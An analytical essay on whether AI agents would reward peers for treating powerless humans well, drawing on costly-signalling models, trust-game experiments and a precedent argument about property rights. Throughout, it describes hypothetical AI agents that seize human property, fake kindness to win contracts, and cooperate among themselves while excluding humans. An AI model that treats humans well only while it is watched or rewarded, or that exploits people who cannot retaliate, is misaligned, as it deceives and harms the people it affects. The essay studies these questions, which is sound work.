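# Would AI agents judge one another by how they treat humans? Kindness to powerless parties as a signal of trustworthiness

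## What the question is, and the ideas it rests on

AI agents are AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision. They write software, buy services, negotiate and hand work to one another. When two agents deal with each other, each has to judge whether the other will keep its word, and it relies largely on the other's past conduct, which may include how it has treated humans. The question is whether agents would take another agent's treatment of humans as evidence of how it will treat them. If they would, an agent might have a selfish reason to treat humans well, even if it cares nothing for humans.

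Suppose a woman owns a small solar farm that feeds a grid run by agent A. A could divert the farm's output to its own machines. She could not stop it, no court would act, and A could buy what she sells for less elsewhere. Agent B is considering a contract to pay A in advance for a year of computing capacity. Once B had paid, A could keep the money and deliver nothing. B can read the grid's records, so it sees what A does with the farm's output.

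If A takes the power, B might conclude that A takes whatever it safely can, and that B will be an easy target once it has paid. But B might equally conclude that A is trustworthy toward other AI agents and not toward humans. If A leaves the farm alone, it may be because A is trustworthy by disposition, because A knows that B is watching, or because the farm is too small to bother with. What B should conclude depends on how often each explanation is true of agents like A. Whether A has reason to care depends on what B concludes and on how much the contract is worth compared with the farm.

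B is the observer, an AI agent deciding whether to deal with another AI agent, A, whose past conduct it can see. A's type is its lasting disposition, either trustworthy or exploitative, which B cannot see directly. A and B are peers, meaning that each would benefit from the other's cooperation and be hurt by its retaliation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be disastrous for humanity, discuss nearly this question in "Won't AIs need the rule of law?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask whether one AI might worry that, if it steals from humans, another will see it as a thief and refuse to work with it, and they answer "Most likely not". They also doubt that there will be a second AI, since one might outrun its competitors and control everything, or several might merge into one. The question matters only if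 several agents of comparable strength need one another.

### When a party is powerless

A powerless party is someone who can neither repay good treatment nor retaliate against bad treatment. Someone who lacks only one of these abilities is not powerless in this sense. A besieged guerrilla band, for example, may have nothing to trade but still be dangerous to rob, while a skilled worker with no legal rights has plenty to offer but no way to retaliate.

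Humans today have both abilities. They own AI systems, pay for the chips and electricity that run them, and decide which systems get copied and which get dropped. They can also retrain a system that misbehaves, or shut it down. A present-day AI system may therefore treat humans well only because it depends on them, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how agents would treat humans who had lost these powers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein start from a world of this kind and argue that current law would probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In their model, each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other for good, so the humans in it are far from powerless.

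Humans would lose the ability to repay AI agents once the agents could do everything humans do, better and for less. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host Daniel Filan sketches such a world around 2100, in which AIs do basically all the work in the economy while humans own land and companies and live off the proceeds. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, accepts the sketch. He contrasts it with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which AIs still want to hire humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

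Humans can repay AI agents by selling or renting them property only if the agents can't simply take it. The woman with the solar farm can charge A for power only if something stops A from helping itself, and if she can't stop it, other agents must. The value of human property then depends on whether agents such as B are willing to enforce ownership.

Humans would lose the ability to retaliate when they could no longer switch off, retrain, sue or sabotage the agents that wronged them. That may take longer than it seems. In the same interview, Assadi notes that a much weaker group can often do a lot of damage before it loses, as insurgencies do. Filan adds that the richer the AIs become, the more there is for humans to wreck, unless the AIs' security also improves. Humans would therefore lose this power gradually, and might keep some of it long after their labour had lost its value. The hard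 case is when they have lost both abilities.

### Reciprocity, reputation and the choice of partners

Biologists and economists have studied for decades why selfish parties cooperate. Their simplest answer is direct reciprocity, in which I help you because we will meet again and you will return the favour. Suppose two agents lend each other spare computing capacity. The lender loses 1 and the borrower gains 3, so each gains 2 in every round in which both lend. An agent that borrows once and never lends gains 3, and then nothing, because its partner stops lending. If the chance of another round is always one half, the partners can expect two rounds and a gain of 4 each, so lending is better. If the chance is only a quarter, they can expect one and a third rounds and a gain of about 2.7 each, so cheating is better. In this simple game, lending is better only when the chance of meeting again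 exceeds the lender's loss divided by the borrower's gain, which here is one third.

Indirect reciprocity sustains cooperation even when two parties never meet again, because those known to have helped others are helped in turn. I help you, others learn of it, and someone else helps me. An agent might lend capacity to a stranger it will never meet again because the loan goes on a public record that the next lender will consult. Good standing is the good reputation an agent earns this way, which entitles it to its peers' cooperation.

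A system of standing needs two kinds of rules. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes an action rule, which tells agents how to treat others given their reputations, and an assessment rule, which determines how each action changes the reputation of whoever performed it. An assessment rule that agents share is called an assessment norm, and it matters most for the solar farm. The norm protects the woman if it lowers A's standing when A robs any owner, but not if it does so only when A robs another AI agent. Agents that treat each other impeccably could have either norm.

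Partner choice is a closely related idea, but here the observer acts in its own interest, not to return a favour or uphold a norm. It wants a partner who will not cheat it, and picks among candidates on the evidence it has. Someone choosing a builder does this when she asks former customers whether he finished the job. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of choice. A Signaller acts, and a Chooser then accepts or rejects the Signaller as a partner. A co-author gives an office example in Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*. Dan tells off his colleague Ted for going on Facebook at work, and Charlotte, another colleague, may now trust Dan not to slack off on an important project. Dan has not helped or harmed Charlotte, but she learns about him from his dealings with someone else, as B learns about A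 from the farm.

### Signals that separate the types

Charlotte's inference is sound only if people who slack off are less likely than others to tell Ted off. The theory of costly signalling explains when such a condition holds. The biologist Amotz Zahavi brought it into the study of animals. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) recounts his 1975 proposal that males grow elaborate ornaments because these are a handicap to survival and so demonstrate genetic quality to mates. The peacock's tail is the usual example.

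In economics the idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, an employer cannot tell apart two kinds of applicant, one worth 1 to the firm and the other worth 2. Both can get education, which doesn't make them more productive. Each unit of education costs the less productive kind 1 and the more productive kind 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets 1.5 units is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without education. A more productive applicant is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. So only the more productive applicants get educated, and the employer's belief that education marks productive workers is confirmed.

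Education works as a signal because it costs the two kinds of applicant different amounts. If it cost both the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence also notes that an attribute can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because the ability that makes it less costly to acquire may be the wrong one for the job. For agents, this means B learns something useful from A's restraint towards humans only if whatever makes that restraint easy for A also makes A honest with B. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the applicants as well as 1.5 does, so their abilities alone do not settle how much education employers come to expect.

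Zahavi's version has held up less well than Spence's. Penn and Számadó call the Handicap Principle erroneous, and *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that an honest signal in a stable equilibrium can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit it. Honesty depends on how the sender's trade-offs vary with its quality, not on waste. The term "costly signal" remains in use, and here it means an act that reveals an agent's type because it is less costly, on balance, for a trustworthy agent than for an exploitative one. A's restraint can therefore inform B even if it costs A nothing, as long as restraint would have been harder for an exploitative agent in A's place.

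### What survives competition

The last idea is evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. The concept comes from biology but applies wherever successful designs get copied. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this copying to happen with AI agents, as companies with weaker designs adopt stronger ones.

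In a population of agents that help everyone, where helping again takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, each agent helps once and receives help once, for a gain of 2. A newcomer that accepts help and gives none gains 3, so its design gets copied and helping dies out. This can change if the agents refuse to help anyone they know to be a non-helper. If they recognise the newcomer half the time, it gains 1.5 on average, which is less than 2, so it cannot spread. If they recognise it only a quarter of the time, it gains 2.25 and does spread. So helping only those in good standing can be stable where helping everyone is not, provided that agents learn of bad conduct often enough.

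In this example the agents record how others treat their peers, but the arithmetic would hold even if they kept no record of how anyone treats humans. If nobody lowered its standing for taking from humans, a discriminating agent that helped every peer in good standing and took what it liked from humans would earn everything its rivals earn, plus the humans' resources.

### The difficulty, and four answers to it

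Kindness to someone who cannot repay it is good evidence of an agent's character because there are few other explanations for it. If A leaves the farm alone when it expects no payment and fears no reprisal, the most likely explanation is that A is the sort of agent that leaves such things alone. Because the woman can neither reward A's restraint nor punish the lack of it, any return has to come from observers such as B.

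But if B rewards restraint, restraint stops being good evidence of character. Suppose the farm is worth 10 to A and an honestly performed contract with B is worth 30. If B deals only with agents that leave humans alone, a trustworthy A gives up the 10 to get the 30. An exploitative A, which plans to pocket B's advance, might make 40 from the contract, so it will leave the farm alone too. B then sees the same conduct from both types and learns nothing. If B ignores the farm, restraint is good evidence again, but A gives up 10 and gets nothing in return. Restraint can be both rewarded and informative only if trustworthy agents lose less by it, on balance, than exploitative ones do, and it is not obvious why they would.

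If AI agents reward their peers for treating humans well, a disposition to preserve humans could survive competition among the agents, even after humans had lost all means of defending themselves. Without that reward, the disposition puts an agent at a disadvantage, and competition will tend to remove it.

There are four views of how AI agents would respond to the way their peers treat humans. The character-signal view is that an agent's treatment of a party it could safely exploit reveals its character, so observers have reason to prefer partners who treat humans well. The precedent view, which Assadi defends in *The case for AI property rights*, is that AI agents would protect humans because each fears being robbed next once robbing the weak becomes normal. The exclusion view, held by Hendrycks and by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that AI agents would cooperate with one another and leave humans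 out, because humans would have nothing to offer them and no way to hurt them. The convention view is that either outcome can be stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the agents' shared norm for judging one another happens to count the treatment of humans.

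## The signalling argument: good treatment of humans as evidence of character

On the character-signal view, B should treat what A does with the solar farm as evidence of whether A will deliver the computing capacity that B wants to buy. Jordan and colleagues used a model of Signallers and Choosers to work out when an observer should act on such evidence. They built the model to explain why people punish wrongdoers who have not harmed them, but they also apply it to helping, and the reasoning covers any act that requires the Signaller to give something up.

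### The partner-choice model

A trustworthy Signaller earns most by cooperating with a partner who trusts it, and an exploitative one earns most by cheating that partner. This difference in incentives requires no assumption about kindness. The Chooser gains by accepting a trustworthy Signaller and loses by accepting an exploitative one.

Before the Chooser decides, the Signaller may perform a costly act. The cost varies between encounters and is either small, meaning less than the Signaller would gain from acceptance, or large, meaning more. If Choosers accept only those who perform the act, both types of Signaller will perform it when the cost is small and skip it when the cost is large. The types differ only in how often they face the small cost, and the model's key assumption is that trustworthy Signallers face it more often.

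A Chooser who sees the act can infer only that the cost was small. The strength of this evidence depends on the informativeness of small costs, which is the chance that a trustworthy Signaller faces a small cost divided by the chance that an exploitative Signaller does. If the chances are 80% and 10%, the ratio is 8. The informativeness of large costs is the exploitative Signaller's chance of a large cost divided by the trustworthy one's, which here is 90% over 20%, or 4.5.

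Let b be the share of trustworthy Signallers times what a Chooser gains by accepting one, and c the share of exploitative Signallers times what a Chooser loses by accepting one. A Chooser who accepts someone at random expects a payoff of b − c, which is a loss when c/b is above 1.

For the signal to work, the Chooser must benefit from accepting those who perform the act and from rejecting those who don't. The Chooser's expected payoff from accepting those who perform it is b times the chance that a trustworthy agent faces a small cost, minus c times the chance that an exploitative agent does. This is positive exactly when the ratio of the first chance to the second, the informativeness of small costs, exceeds c/b. Similarly, rejecting those who don't perform the act benefits the Chooser when the informativeness of large costs exceeds b/c.

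When both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) where Signallers perform the act whenever the cost is small and Choosers accept only those who perform it. If c/b is below 1, there is a second equilibrium in which Choosers accept everyone and nobody performs the act. If c/b is above 1, Choosers lose by accepting everyone, and signalling is the only equilibrium that passes the paper's test of whether natural selection would be likely to favour it. Signalling also spread in the paper's computer simulations, where strategies that earned more became more common.

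### Sparing humans as the costly act

Suppose the act is treating humans well, and that 100 of 300 agents are trustworthy and the other 200 are exploitative. A trustworthy partner is worth +1 to an observer and an exploitative one −1, so b is 1/3, c is 2/3 and c/b is 2. An observer that picks a partner at random loses a third of a point on average. Trustworthy agents treat humans well 80% of the time, and exploitative agents do so 10% of the time.

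Of the 100 agents that treat humans well, 80 are trustworthy, so good treatment raises the chance that an agent is trustworthy from 1/3 to 4/5. Of the 200 that treat humans badly, only 20 are trustworthy, so bad treatment lowers the chance to 1/10. An observer expects to gain 0.6 by accepting an agent from the first group and to lose 0.8 by accepting one from the second. Both conditions hold easily. Good treatment is 8 times as likely from a trustworthy agent as from an exploitative one, well above the threshold of 2, and bad treatment is 4.5 times as likely from an exploitative agent as from a trustworthy one, well above the threshold of 1/2. Because c/b is above 1, the signalling equilibrium is the only one. An agent that cares nothing for humans would then treat them well whenever it lost less by doing so than it gained from a partnership.

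Suppose next that sparing humans requires very little sacrifice, perhaps because the agents have grown so rich that a solar farm hardly matters to them. Exploitative agents now spare humans 70% of the time. Of the agents that treat humans well, 80 are trustworthy and 140 are exploitative, so the chance that such an agent is trustworthy is only about 0.36. An observer that accepted one would expect to lose. Good treatment of humans is no longer a strong enough signal to justify accepting an agent, even though the trustworthy agents behave as well as before.

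| How often exploitative agents treat humans well | Informativeness of good treatment | Chance of trustworthiness after good treatment | Observer's expected gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.57 | +0.14 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

Once observers ignore the signal, treating humans well wins an agent no contracts, and in the model even a small cost is reason enough not to do it. Rich agents might still leave humans alone, as some hope, because it would cost them so little, but they wouldn't be doing it for their reputation.

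The signal's usefulness also depends on how common trustworthy agents are. With the original 80% and 10%, and partners worth +1 or −1, it works only while they make up between about 11% and 82% of the population. Below that range, agents that treat humans well are still more likely than not to be exploitative, because exploitative agents are so common. Above it, an observer is better off accepting even an agent that robs humans, because that agent is probably honest with its peers. Higher stakes narrow the range. If a bad partner is worth −5 instead of −1, one trustworthy agent in three is no longer enough, because c/b rises to 10 while the informativeness of good treatment stays at 8.

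Good treatment of humans by present-day AI systems is weak evidence of character, because these systems depend on humans and an exploitative one has nearly as much reason to behave well as a trustworthy one. It would become better evidence as humans grew weaker and exploitative agents lost their self-interested reasons for treating them well.

### Whether honest signals must be costly

In the model, a larger sacrifice by A for the sake of humans is not in itself a reason for B to trust it more. As with education in Spence's example, B learns nothing from a sacrifice that is the same for both types, however large it is. Suppose that a contract with B is worth 30 to either type, and that a trustworthy agent gives up 10 by sparing humans while an exploitative one gives up 50. Only the trustworthy agent then spares humans, so B can rely on the signal. This holds even if the trustworthy agent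 gives up nothing.

Zahavi disagreed on this last point, and Számadó and colleagues' proof against him is fairly simple in outline. A signaller asks a receiver for some amount z of a resource. The honest amount, ẑ, is the amount that it suits the receiver to give. Without any further cost, the signaller would gain by asking for more. Near ẑ, its benefit changes at some rate B′ as z rises. Honesty requires a trade-off, written T, whose slope at ẑ is −B′, so that the two cancel and asking for a little more brings no gain. T must also curve so that the signaller's payoff peaks at ẑ. The full expression for T also includes a term D, the signaller's cost at ẑ. D shifts the signaller's whole payoff up or down without moving its peak, so the honest signal is equally stable whether D is positive, zero or negative.

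The potential cost of cheating keeps signallers honest (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*). *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* simulates microbes that signal to one another before they cooperate. Cooperators produce a baseline signal at no cost, while liars incur a cost to produce the same signal. Liars appeared only where signalling and responding both had very low costs, and even there they stayed very rare.

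An agent that never considers taking what belongs to others is in the same position as the cooperators. It spares the farm without effort, while an exploitative agent has to pass up a gain it wants.

A signal can separate honest agents from cheats if it costs the honest ones less. *Cooperating to show that you care* adds that honest signallers may instead benefit more, as a hungry chick gains more from begging for food than a full one does. This helps with the earlier difficulty that a single contract was worth 40 to a cheat and only 30 to an honest A. If B renews every year with a partner that delivers, an honest A earns 90 over three years, while a cheat still earns 40 once. Suppose that leaving humans alone over those years means giving up 50. Only the honest agent will do it. If it means giving up only 10, as with the solar farm, both will do it and B can't tell them apart. Among agents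 that deal with each other repeatedly, then, restraint towards humans can be both rewarded and informative, but only if what the agents forgo is worth more to a cheat than a single swindle.

### What would link honesty to kindness

The model assumes that trustworthy Signallers more often face small costs of signalling. Jordan and colleagues offer two reasons in the case of punishment. Whatever makes cooperation worthwhile for someone, such as a grateful victim or an institution that rewards good conduct, also makes it worthwhile to deter harm to others. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them when the wrongdoer retaliates. Helping is more closely linked to trustworthiness, because both helping and honouring trust mean giving something up to benefit someone else. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, add that helping is also a purer signal,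 since someone who punishes may do so out of spite.

These reasons apply poorly when the human is powerless. Gratitude is worth nothing to A if the woman with the solar farm has no way to express it, and an institution that rewarded A for sparing her would already be protecting her. The incentives that make A honest with B don't by themselves give A a reason to be kind to her. Any link between the two would have to come from A's dispositions. For instance, training might have instilled a general reluctance to take things, which A then applies to humans and peers alike. Whether AI agents have dispositions that general is an empirical question.

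Patience might also make good treatment of humans a sign of trustworthiness. In the signalling model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people who value the future are more likely both to contribute to a joint project and to repay trust later, so observers can take contributing as evidence that someone will repay trust. A patient agent would likewise give up the farm to win later contracts, and honour those contracts to win still later ones, even if it didn't care about humans at all.

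In the same model, however, none of the conditions for equilibrium includes the benefit of the contribution to others. Contributions work as signals because the contributor gives something up, and they would work equally well if they benefited nobody, as is the case with some displays of loyalty. An observer that wanted proof of patience could therefore ask A to give up computing capacity for no purpose, or to hand it to the observer's allies. The signalling argument gives agents a reason to want some sacrifice from one another, but showing that the sacrifice will be kindness to humans requires a further argument.

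### The experiment

Jordan and colleagues tested the model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the version most relevant here, with 409 pairs, the Signaller first decided whether to share money with a third participant, the Recipient. The Signaller and the Chooser then played a trust game. The Chooser could send the Signaller any part of a sum of money, the experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the Signaller decided how much to give back. When deciding whether to share, Signallers knew that Choosers could send them different amounts depending on that decision.

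Of the Signallers, 81% shared. Choosers sent 39 percentage points more of their money to those who had shared than to those who had not, and the sharers returned 25 percentage points more. Choosers treated helping a third party as evidence of how the helper would treat them, and it was good evidence even though the helpers knew they were being watched.

The Recipient resembled a powerless party in that he could not repay or punish the Signaller. Otherwise he was the same kind of participant as the Chooser, recruited in the same way, and she could easily imagine herself in his place. B has no such reason to see itself in the owner of a solar farm, and the experiment did not test how Choosers would judge kindness to someone they regarded as a different sort of being. The experimenters also did not vary how much people gained by being trustworthy. They measured inclinations that people brought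 from daily life, where, according to the paper, the same incentives encourage both helping and honesty. AI agents would bring inclinations shaped by their training and their competitors.

### When observers have better evidence

Two further groups in the experiment are relevant to whether observers would go on caring about humans. In one, with 397 pairs, Signallers could not share but could pay to punish someone else who had refused to share. Choosers sent punishers 16 points more than non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 points more. In the other, with 393 pairs, Signallers could do both. Sharing kept almost all of its value as a signal, but punishment lost most of its value. Choosers sent punishers only 4 points more, punishers were no more trustworthy than anyone else, and 30% of Signallers punished, compared with 41% when they could not share.

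In the model, when one signal is much more informative than another, the only equilibrium is one in which Choosers demand the stronger signal and ignore the weaker one, and Signallers stop sending the weaker one. An agent's treatment of humans could be the weaker signal, and its record with other AI agents the stronger one.

If trustworthy agents among the 300 described earlier keep their contracts with peers 95% of the time and exploitative agents 5% of the time, independently of how they treat humans, observers will accept an agent that keeps its contracts but robs humans, since it is trustworthy with probability 0.68. They will reject one that breaks its contracts but is good to humans, since its probability is 0.17. Knowing how an agent treats humans therefore never changes an observer's decision, so agents gain nothing by being kind to them.

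But these numbers overstate how informative an agent's record with peers is. Peers can retaliate, so an exploitative agent has every reason to keep its contracts with them until it gets a very profitable chance to cheat. If exploitative agents keep contracts 70% of the time, a clean record raises the probability that an agent is trustworthy only from 0.33 to about 0.40, so an observer would be wrong to rely on it alone. For an agent with a clean record, that probability rises to 0.84 if it also treats humans well and falls to 0.13 if it treats them badly.

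The signalling argument is the best reason for observers to look at how agents treat the powerless in particular. It holds only if exploitative agents are honest with their peers out of fear, and if observers have no other way to learn an agent's character, such as reliably inspecting its code.

### Kindness without calculation

People seem to judge both whether someone helps and how they come to do it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. We are impressed by those who agree at once and wary of those who first ask how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explain this with a game played with envelopes.

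In each round player 1 receives an envelope containing the size of the temptation to cheat. She may open it before deciding whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees whether she opened it and whether she cooperated, then continues or ends the relationship. Suppose cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of 1 per round and, if player 2 continues, there is an 80% chance of another round. The relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. Cheating gives her a payoff of 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 10 in the rest.

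If player 2 objects only to cheating, player 1 will open the envelopes and cheat when she finds a 10, since 10 is more than 5. If he leaves as soon as she opens one, she must choose between cooperating without looking, for 5, and cheating without looking, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, so she cooperates. Player 2 has good reason to insist that she not look if he gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she cheats, because a partner who cooperates nine times out of ten is then worse than no partner. In general, if the relationship is worth more to player 1 than the average temptation but less than the greatest, cooperating without looking is stable and cooperating after looking is not. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar case for a game played only once.

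One variant of the envelope game, in which player 1 can look to learn how likely the relationship is to continue, is close to the question about humans. Not looking then means treating people well without first checking whether they will ever be able to return it. Suppose A checks whether the woman with the solar farm can hit back, and spares her only because she can. B is strong today, but newer agents may overtake it. An agent that checks first may then drop B, just as it would stop sparing her if she could no longer hit back. B would do better with a partner that never checked. Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to the biologist Robert Trivers, who warned in 1971 against people who make amends out of calculation, because they may cheat later when nobody is likely to find out or the victim is unlikely to survive.

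B has this reason only if A could one day face a temptation larger than the relationship is worth, and only if A's cheating would do B serious harm. For a small contract, B can accept a calculating partner. The argument also requires that nobody can look secretly. This is plausible for humans, since people who deliberate take longer and ask questions. But an AI agent could weigh the woman's power in a moment and show no sign of it, unless B could inspect its reasoning. In the hard case, every agent already knows that humans are powerless, so A can't decline to find out. It can only leave the fact out of its decisions, which is harder for B to verify.

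The experimental support is thin. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) let subjects choose whether to see the exact cost of cooperating, and in a second experiment measured how long subjects spent considering it. People cooperated without calculating more often when others could observe how they decided, and those who did so both seemed and were more trustworthy. But FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists, under the same title, one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed. That attempt was part of a larger project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, in which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) replicated 54% of the studies they repeated and measured effects that averaged 45% of the original size. The theory may still be right about people, but it shouldn't carry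 much weight until someone reproduces the result.

Research on why people behave well when unobserved is also only partly encouraging. Jordan and Rand argue that people act by default as if their reputation were at stake, because checking whether it is takes effort and makes them look calculating. In their anonymous experiments, subjects punished selfishness more when they had no chance to show their goodness by sharing, although nobody could have given them credit for punishing. This difference was larger among people who deliberate less. Checking takes an AI agent almost no effort, so one of the two reasons for the habit does not apply to it.

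### Faking the signal

The main objection to the signalling argument is that agents will fake any signal they know others reward. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) tested this with 215 subjects at Oxford University. Each subject first divided £8 with a stranger, keeping either £7 or £4.50. Later each played a trust game in which a truster could play safe, leaving the truster with £3 and the trustee with £2, or send money. If the truster sent money, the trustee could return some, leaving the truster with £5 and the trustee with £6, or keep it all, leaving the truster with £1 and the trustee with £10.

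Most subjects divided the £8 without knowing that a trust game would follow. Others knew from the start, and knew they could reveal their division to the truster, so they could be generous just to win trust. Generosity cost £2.50. If the truster sent the money, a trustee who planned to keep it all stood to gain £8, while one who planned to return some stood to gain only £4. Dishonest trustees therefore had the stronger financial incentive to be generous. Generosity was worthwhile for them if it raised the chance of being trusted by more than about 31 percentage points, whereas honest trustees needed an increase of more than about 63.

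Over the whole experiment, generosity was a good sign of trustworthiness. Of the generous subjects, 80% went on to return money, against 28% of the others. On these figures, trustworthy subjects had been generous about six times as often as untrustworthy ones. Knowing about the trust game led some subjects to fake generosity. The share who were generous and then kept the money was 3% among those who didn't know about the game and 11% among those who did. About 85% of the generous subjects were trustworthy in the first group, and about two thirds in the second. But there were only ten such fakers in all, and the paper's own test of whether the link between generosity and trustworthiness had weakened was not statistically significant.

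Trusters were somewhat wary of generosity that might have been strategic. They trusted people who had been generous without knowing about the trust game significantly more than people they knew nothing about. They did not trust people whose generosity might have been strategic significantly more than people they knew nothing about, although the difference between the two generous groups was not significant. Trusters who cheated when they were trustees themselves were the wariest. Of these, 63% trusted after generosity that could not have been strategic, and 40% after generosity that could have been.

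In another condition, trustees could claim to have been generous, whether or not it was true. Of those who had been mean, 60% lied about it, and 78% of the liars then kept the money. So at the solar farm, B should rely on the grid's records and give little weight to A's own account of how it treats humans.

So faking weakened the signal in this experiment but did not destroy it. Gambetta and Przepiorka suggest that people can't be strategic all the time, and that even would-be fakers relax when the sums are small. They expect much more scheming when the stakes are high. Neither reason for optimism applies to AI agents, which can think strategically about every transaction and may be bargaining over whole data centres. Generosity with no expectation of reward would also be scarce, because agents who know that their peers read the records would know that any recorded generosity might be rewarded.

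A better reply is that a signal can remain useful despite a good deal of faking. In the example with 300 agents, observers still benefit from the signal as long as exploitative agents treat humans well less than 40% of the time. If faking went beyond that, observers would stop rewarding good treatment, so fakers would have no reason to continue. Agents that treat humans well out of habit or disposition would carry on, and their conduct would become informative again. Faking might therefore settle near the point where the signal is barely useful, provided that enough agents treat humans well whether or not anyone rewards them. If every agent treated humans well only to win contracts, good treatment would not become informative again after observers stopped rewarding it.

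Faked kindness still benefits the humans who receive it. The woman keeps her farm whether A spares it out of good character or to impress B. But if A is faking, it has no reason to spare the farm once it has what it wanted from B, or when nobody is watching.

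## The precedent argument: AI agents protecting humans for fear of being next

If A takes the solar farm's output, B may learn that, regardless of A's character, an agent can rob a weak owner and get away with it. Every other agent that reads the grid's records learns the same thing and may expect more robberies, by any agent. On the character-signal view, B would avoid A, but on the precedent view, B would worry about everyone, because B has property too and may not always be able to defend it.

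B then has a selfish reason to stop A, whether or not kindness is linked to honesty. B could be certain that A keeps its contracts with peers and still want A to leave the farm alone. But this reason covers only humans' property and, at most, their lives, so it would not lead B to help a human in need who owned nothing.

### Alaska and the fear of being next

Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion, and Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take it. The law forbids it, but 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and Alaskans could not win a war against them. He argues that part of the answer is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but the main reason is that such a seizure would frighten everyone else. Property owners in Ohio would wonder whether they were next. Even people who felt safe would find less to buy, because others would stop building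 things they expected to lose.

His main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse. But because they hit the people who grew the food and ran the factories, the collapse is good evidence that an economy needs secure property for those who do its work. In the hard case, though, humans would do none of the work.

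Filan raises this difficulty in the interview. He argues that property rights are useful because they let productive parties plan and invest, so an economy that no longer needs human work would lose little by denying those rights to humans. He adds that his own position is much like an Alaskan's, but a powerful AI agent's position is nothing like a human's.

Assadi replies with a hypothetical in which weak, middling and strong AI agents (he labels them A, B and C) divide the economy's work and humans rank below all three. If the strong agents rob the humans, the weak agents will see that they could be next. Filan asks why they should think so while they still do useful work, since the agents could rob only those who contribute nothing. Assadi answers that better agents will one day replace the weak ones, which will still own what they have earned. The weak agents will then be where the humans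 were, and will have helped to establish the rule that the strong may rob the useless. The middling agents face the same prospect later. He says that, similarly, people who plan to retire should not want a rule that those who don't work don't eat.

Strong agents that never expected to become obsolete would have no such fear. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate to rob humans, because weaker agents worried about their own property might strike or demand higher pay. Suppose the weaker agents earn 40 a year and, after seeing humans robbed, ask for 5% more to cover the risk. The strong agents then pay 2 more every year. If they took property worth 10 from the humans, they are worse off from the sixth year on.

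Filan objects that the strong agents could also rob the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured machines, which makes conquest more tempting than it would be in Alaska. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weak agents about to lose everything could wreck the data centre they run on. Both leave open whether that would remain true as computers became more valuable. Either way, the restraint on the strong agents comes from the weak agents' power to strike or retaliate. Humans benefit only if the weak agents take the humans' fate as a sign of their own.

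### Hanson, Barnett and the role of law

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*. Living among far more capable robots, he wrote, should be much like "choosing a nation in which to retire". Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care most about whether the locals respect their property. Hanson's condition was that the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he therefore recommended that humans make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent relative to other distinctions, and share institutions with the robots.

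The retirement comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. A country that protects its retirees is mostly protecting its own citizens, who all expect to grow old. Retirees who dislike one country can also choose another, which humans in the hard case could not do.

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* supplies the reasoning that Hanson largely left out. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes. Law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that anyone who robs the weak faces someone stronger. A majority could still agree to rob one minority and then go back to keeping the law. But everyone would then expect others to join in the next time, which would make the next robbery easier to organise, and many members of the first majority could end up in the next minority. Some agents may be sure that they will always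 be on the winning side, but the more agents lack that confidence, the harder it is to assemble a majority.

Matthew Barnett, another advocate of legal rights for AIs, has made the same case in online discussions by comparing obsolete AIs to the elderly. He argues that societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80 partly because younger people would wonder when their turn would come. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he makes a related argument about AIs of roughly human ability. An AI that wanted only to maximize paperclips would do better by earning money to buy them than by stealing, because a thief risks imprisonment or deactivation. This is ordinary deterrence, which works only while someone can punish the AI.

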